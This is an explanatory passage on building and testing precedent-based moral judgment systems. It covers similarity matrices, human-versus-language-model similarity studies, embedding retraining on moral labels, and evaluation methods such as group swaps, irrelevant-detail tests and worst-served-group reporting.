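Here *y* is the list of scores for the known cases, *K* is the matrix of similarities among those cases, and *K*\* contains the similarities between known and new cases. The program predicts a new case's score by combining the known scores, giving more weight to the cases that most resemble the new one. The inverse matrix, *K*⁻¹, stops near-identical known cases from counting twice.

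In the bag case, suppose similarity is 1 minus distance, the deliberate theft has a blame score of 100, and the excused mistake has a score of 0. The two precedents differ in both features, so their similarity is 0 and *K* has no effect. With Group 1's measure, the man's case has a similarity of 0.2 to the theft and 0.8 to the mistake, so the predicted blame is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20. With Group 2's measure, it is 70. Two programs given the same precedents and blame scores can therefore make very different predictions about the next case.

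Suppose the developer adds a second theft of medicine that has a similarity of 0.9 to the first and the same blame score. For Group 1, the prediction becomes 0.2 × (100 + 100) / (1 + 0.9), or about 21. The near-copy barely changes this prediction, although near-copies can change the winner of a Borda count. The table shows how the prediction changes if one kind of similarity is wrong by 0.1.

| Error in the program's matrix | Predicted blame |
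|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| The two thefts have a similarity of 0.8, not 0.9 | 22 |
| The man's case has a similarity of 0.3 to each theft, not 0.2 | 32 |

Wynn and colleagues showed that this pattern holds generally under simplifying assumptions. Errors grow as the program's matrix departs from people's, and mistakes about how new cases resemble known ones cause larger errors than equally large mistakes about how known cases resemble each other. "Error" here means a departure from what the program would have predicted with people's own matrix, which isn't necessarily morally correct.

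### Fifty actions

They then tested the idea with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. Twenty people rated how ethical each action was from 0 to 100. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were, and each of the 1,225 pairs received more than 20 ratings. The researchers obtained a similarity matrix from each of 20 language models, either by comparing embeddings or by asking the model to rate each pair.

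A program with one of these matrices spent 1,000 rounds choosing among 25 of the actions and learning from the ethical ratings of its choices. It then chose among the other 25 without feedback. Programs whose matrices were more like people's generally chose better actions. On the new actions, the correlation between a matrix's resemblance to people's and the average ethical rating of the program's choices was .50 when the researchers measured resemblance using only similarities among known actions. It was .77 when they used similarities between known and new actions, as the theory predicts.

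The same was true of eight other qualities, including honesty, fairness and loyalty. The exception was an action's difficulty, where a more human-like matrix didn't help with new actions. The researchers suggest that difficulty varies too much from person to person.

Language models differ in many ways besides their similarity judgments, so these correlations alone can't establish cause. But the researchers also changed the matrices directly. In more than 2,300 simulated runs, performance fell as they scrambled more of a matrix, and a badly scrambled matrix was worse than no similarity information. When they gradually shifted each language model's matrix towards people's, performance improved.

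GPT-4's matrix matched people's best, but the match was only .396. Noise in the human ratings probably explains little of this gap, since averages from samples of about this size were fairly reliable in the Texas study. Newer models may do better. The researchers also tested nine chatbots directly, without the simple program. Most averaged less than one immoral choice, and the correlation between human-like similarity and performance was only 0.1. The evidence that similarity matters is therefore strong for simple programs but much weaker for chatbots facing easy choices.

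"People" here means English-speaking internet users in the United States, whose answers the researchers combined into one matrix. The survey asked only how similar two actions were, without mentioning morality. It's a little surprising that such a general question helped with so many values. A question about moral similarity might help more, but it might also reveal larger differences between groups.

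These results suggest that a developer with a limited budget should collect fewer comparisons between two precedents and more between a precedent and the kind of new case the system will handle.

### Installing a chosen measure

If a program uses a written list of features, the developer can build in a group's measure by changing the weight on each feature. Replacing 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.3 and 0.7 turns Group 1's measure into Group 2's, and outsiders can see what changed.

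No single number in an embedding represents intent. A developer could give each number its own weight and choose weights that reproduce the group's ratings, but with perhaps a thousand weights and only a few dozen ratings, the weights could fit almost perfectly and still be useless for new cases. It would be safer to have a language model score each case on a short list of features that raters supplied, then fit a weight for each feature. This keeps the measure readable, though it depends on the model's ability to recognise the features.

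The developer can also retrain the embedding itself. In *Morality is Non-Binary* (2024), Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah did this in three steps, using about 35,000 tweets that raters had labelled with ten moral elements, such as care, harm, loyalty and betrayal.

1. The program picks a tweet and finds another with the same moral labels.
2. It finds a third tweet with opposing labels, such as care instead of harm, or with labels from an unrelated part of morality.
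3. Training adjusts the embedding to bring the first two tweets closer together and push the third away.

The researchers tested the retrained embedding by having a program sort words from a separate dictionary of moral terms into ten clusters. With this embedding, 71% of the words belonged to the most common moral category in their cluster, compared with 56% for the original embedding and 45% for one retrained on the same tweets without the labels. The original embedding divided most naturally into two clusters, which the researchers interpret as things to do and things not to do. Human labels therefore seem necessary for finer moral distinctions.

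Park and colleagues trained on moral labels rather than similarity ratings, but their method needs only sets of three texts, which triads provide. The program would move the man's case towards the mistake and away from the theft for Group 1, and do the reverse for Group 2.

Retraining can also make an embedding pick up incidental features of the examples. In the new embedding, tweets about care were unexpectedly similar to tweets about purity (0.50 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.25 for care and fairness). The researchers suspect this is because tweets about Hurricane Sandy often mentioned God in both categories. Likewise, if a developer's examples of honest mistakes all take place in markets, the embedding may represent other market cases as similar to honest mistakes. Varying the setting within each type of case should reduce this risk.

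Park and colleagues also settled disagreements among raters by majority vote, which they acknowledge suppresses minority views. A developer could avoid this suppression by training on each group's answers separately. The tweets were in English and mostly about American topics.

A third approach keeps the embedding unchanged and has a language model accept or reject each precedent it retrieves, as in case law grounding. The instructions might require the model to reject any precedent in which the person's intentions were different. This approach takes few resources, and people can read and criticise the instructions. But the model still has to decide whether the intentions were different, so its original sense of similarity still affects the result. It also can't accept a precedent that was never retrieved.

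A developer could combine the approaches by using a retrained embedding to produce a long list of candidates and a model with written instructions to choose from it. The developer would then need to test the whole system, because a good embedding can't make up for a model that doesn't follow its instructions.

### Predicting comparisons the system hasn't seen

The first test is whether the system can predict a group's judgments about cases that were not in its training data. The developer should hold back whole cases, not just pairs of cases. If the developer holds back pairs at random, both cases in a pair will usually have appeared in other training pairs, which makes the test too easy.

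Holding back 25 of 50 cases leaves 300 pairs for training. Another 625 pairs compare a training case with a held-back one, and these deserve the most attention because they correspond to *K*\*. The remaining 300 compare two held-back cases.

An accuracy score is hard to interpret without a comparison, so the developer should report how well the unmodified model predicts the same ratings and how well the measure built for Group 1 predicts Group 2's ratings. If that measure predicts both groups' ratings equally well, it has probably captured only what the groups share. Because the ratings are noisy, even a perfect measure would be expected to correlate with a group's average ratings at only about the square root of those averages' reliability, or .94 if the reliability is .88.

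This test should use triads as well as ratings, because a system that predicts most distances well can still rank the wrong precedent first when two are almost equally close.

### Swapping one group's measure for another's

Good predictions don't show whether the choice of group affects anyone. To find out, the developer can run the system twice on the same cases, once with each group's measure, and count the verdicts that change. Everything else must stay the same, including the precedents, their verdicts and the underlying model. Otherwise it would be unclear what caused the changes, as it was with the moderators' juries in the jury learning study.

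Some verdicts will change because of noise alone. The developer can estimate how many by randomly splitting Group 1's raters in half, building a measure from each half, and swapping one measure for the other. If swapping groups changes 8% of verdicts and swapping halves changes 7%, the choice of group hardly matters. Each half has fewer raters than the full group, so the developer should use equally small samples when it swaps groups.

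The result also depends heavily on the test cases. Suppose intent and harm can each take any value from 0 to 1, and the system has only the two bag precedents. If the test cases are spread evenly over all combinations, the groups' measures give different verdicts in about 33% of them. If harm always rises in step with intent, the measures never disagree. A developer could therefore get a low rate of disagreement by choosing cases where intent and harm rise together.

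The developer should therefore report two figures. One, from a random sample of the cases the system handles, shows how often the choice of population matters in practice. The other, from cases chosen because their features support conflicting decisions, shows how much that choice can matter. Because a simple count gives a deleted comment the same weight as a lost home, the developer should also list the most serious changes separately.

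### Changing details that shouldn't matter

A measure can fit a group's ratings and still depend on the wrong features. Wynn and colleagues showed this with a deliberately silly matrix that compared actions only by the length of their descriptions. While learning the ethical ratings, a program using this matrix made about 594 bad choices in 1,000 rounds, compared with about 38 for a program using a matrix of people's similarity judgments. Real embeddings may have a milder form of this flaw.

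The developer can test whether irrelevant details affect the system by changing the man's name, the colour of the bag or the order of the sentences, and checking whether it retrieves a different precedent. Someone has to decide which details are irrelevant, so it's best to use ones that every group has agreed to ignore. The developer should also change details that do matter, such as whether the man had read the name tag, because a system that ignores almost everything would pass the first test.

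Some evidence suggests that language models struggle to pick out morally relevant features from irrelevant details. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked six models and a group of lay people to list the morally relevant features of various situations and divide 100 points among them by importance. Nearly 600 people then compared the answers two at a time. When the situations came from published research, four of the six models did better than the lay people at identifying relevant features. The researchers then wrote 12 new situations that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, and a second group of nearly 600 people judged the answers. This time, three models did worse than the lay people and none did significantly better.

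The gaps were modest. The weakest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would win about 41% of comparisons with the lay answers, where 50% would mean equal quality. The lay answers also had an advantage, because the researchers picked the best of several lay answers for each situation but used each model's first answer. The new situations differed from the old ones in more than irrelevant details. For example, the models couldn't have seen the new ones in training. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not apply to current models.

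The study still gives a good reason to test systems on messy descriptions. A case written by a researcher usually mentions little besides intent and harm, while a real user may first describe the market, the weather and an old quarrel. A developer could also use the 100-point format to ask a model for its weights, then compare them with the weights that best explain its verdicts. If the two sets differ, the model's explanations are a poor guide to the measure it uses.

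In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether models contradict themselves when a prompt is reworded. They wrote four scenarios, including one about lying to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts based on each of three ethical theories, 36 in total. They translated the answers of three small open models into formal logic and looked for contradictions between answers to prompts based on the same theory.

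With prompts about duties, seven of the nine pairs of answers about the mother conflicted (78%), but none did in two of the other scenarios. Across all four scenarios, the conflict rate was 25% for prompts about duties and about 19% for prompts about consequences.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. One prompt asks whether it is right to lie to the mother, and another asks whether it is right to tell her the truth, so the answers should differ. In the researchers' main example, both answers say that the choice depends on several considerations. The researchers treated them as conflicting because one describes what the decision depends on while the other states an obligation to weigh honesty against harm, but few people would call that a contradiction.

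A developer could run a cleaner version by keeping the question and facts the same, changing only the wording, and comparing the verdicts. It should also repeat the original wording several times, because a model can give different answers to identical prompts. Only differences larger than those between repeats suggest that the wording matters.

### The worst-served group

Average accuracy can hide that a measure works badly for a small group. Suppose that for nine-tenths of its users, a system picks the precedent they consider closest 90% of the time, but for the rest it does so only 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 86%. The developer should report accuracy for each group, along with the number of changed verdicts and the effect of irrelevant details.

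The lowest score needs careful interpretation because some group will always come last. If the model is right 80% of the time for each of ten groups and the developer tests 100 comparisons from each, the lowest score will typically be about 74% by chance. The developer should therefore retest the worst-served group with new comparisons before deciding that something is wrong. For a very small group, even the retest may be inconclusive, and the developer should report that instead of leaving the group out.

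If the low score is real, there are at least two likely causes. The group's members may disagree, in which case no single measure will predict them all well. Or the system may be missing a feature that matters to them, which asking them to explain some of the system's mistakes could reveal. More training data would help with neither problem unless the developers also changed the features or how they group people.

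### Objections and repeat surveys

Survey tests cover only the cases the developer thought to include. People who receive a verdict may notice other problems, but only if the system shows them which precedent it used and which features it counted as relevant. The man with the bag could then object in three ways.

- He could say that the description is wrong, for example because the owner had swapped the bags. Someone should correct the facts and run the case again.
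- He could say that the precedent itself was wrongly decided. The objection then concerns a verdict, not the measure.
- He could accept the facts and the precedent but deny that his case resembles it. This is a direct challenge to the measure.

The third kind of objection is the most useful for improving the measure, but the man has a stake in the answer. The developer could turn his objection into a new triad and show it to raters who don't know how the case came out. If many of them agree with him, the system probably needs a new feature or different weights. After any change, the developer should rerun all the tests, because retraining an embedding to fix one comparison can change others.

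A low number of objections doesn't show that people are satisfied, because some won't know that they can object and others won't have the time or confidence. The developer could check by asking a random sample of people whether the precedent in their case was a fair comparison.

People's views also change, so a developer can ask a new sample to judge the same comparisons every year or two, keeping the wording and recruitment method the same. Small shifts, like small differences between groups, will be hard to detect unless each sample is large.

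Replacing the underlying model can change the measure even if people's views stay the same. The new model may place the same cases at different distances or interpret the same instructions differently. The developer can test for this by running old cases through the new version and counting the verdicts that change. If many do, the developer needs to find out whether the new version is closer to the group's judgments before using it, and decide what to do about people who received the old verdicts.
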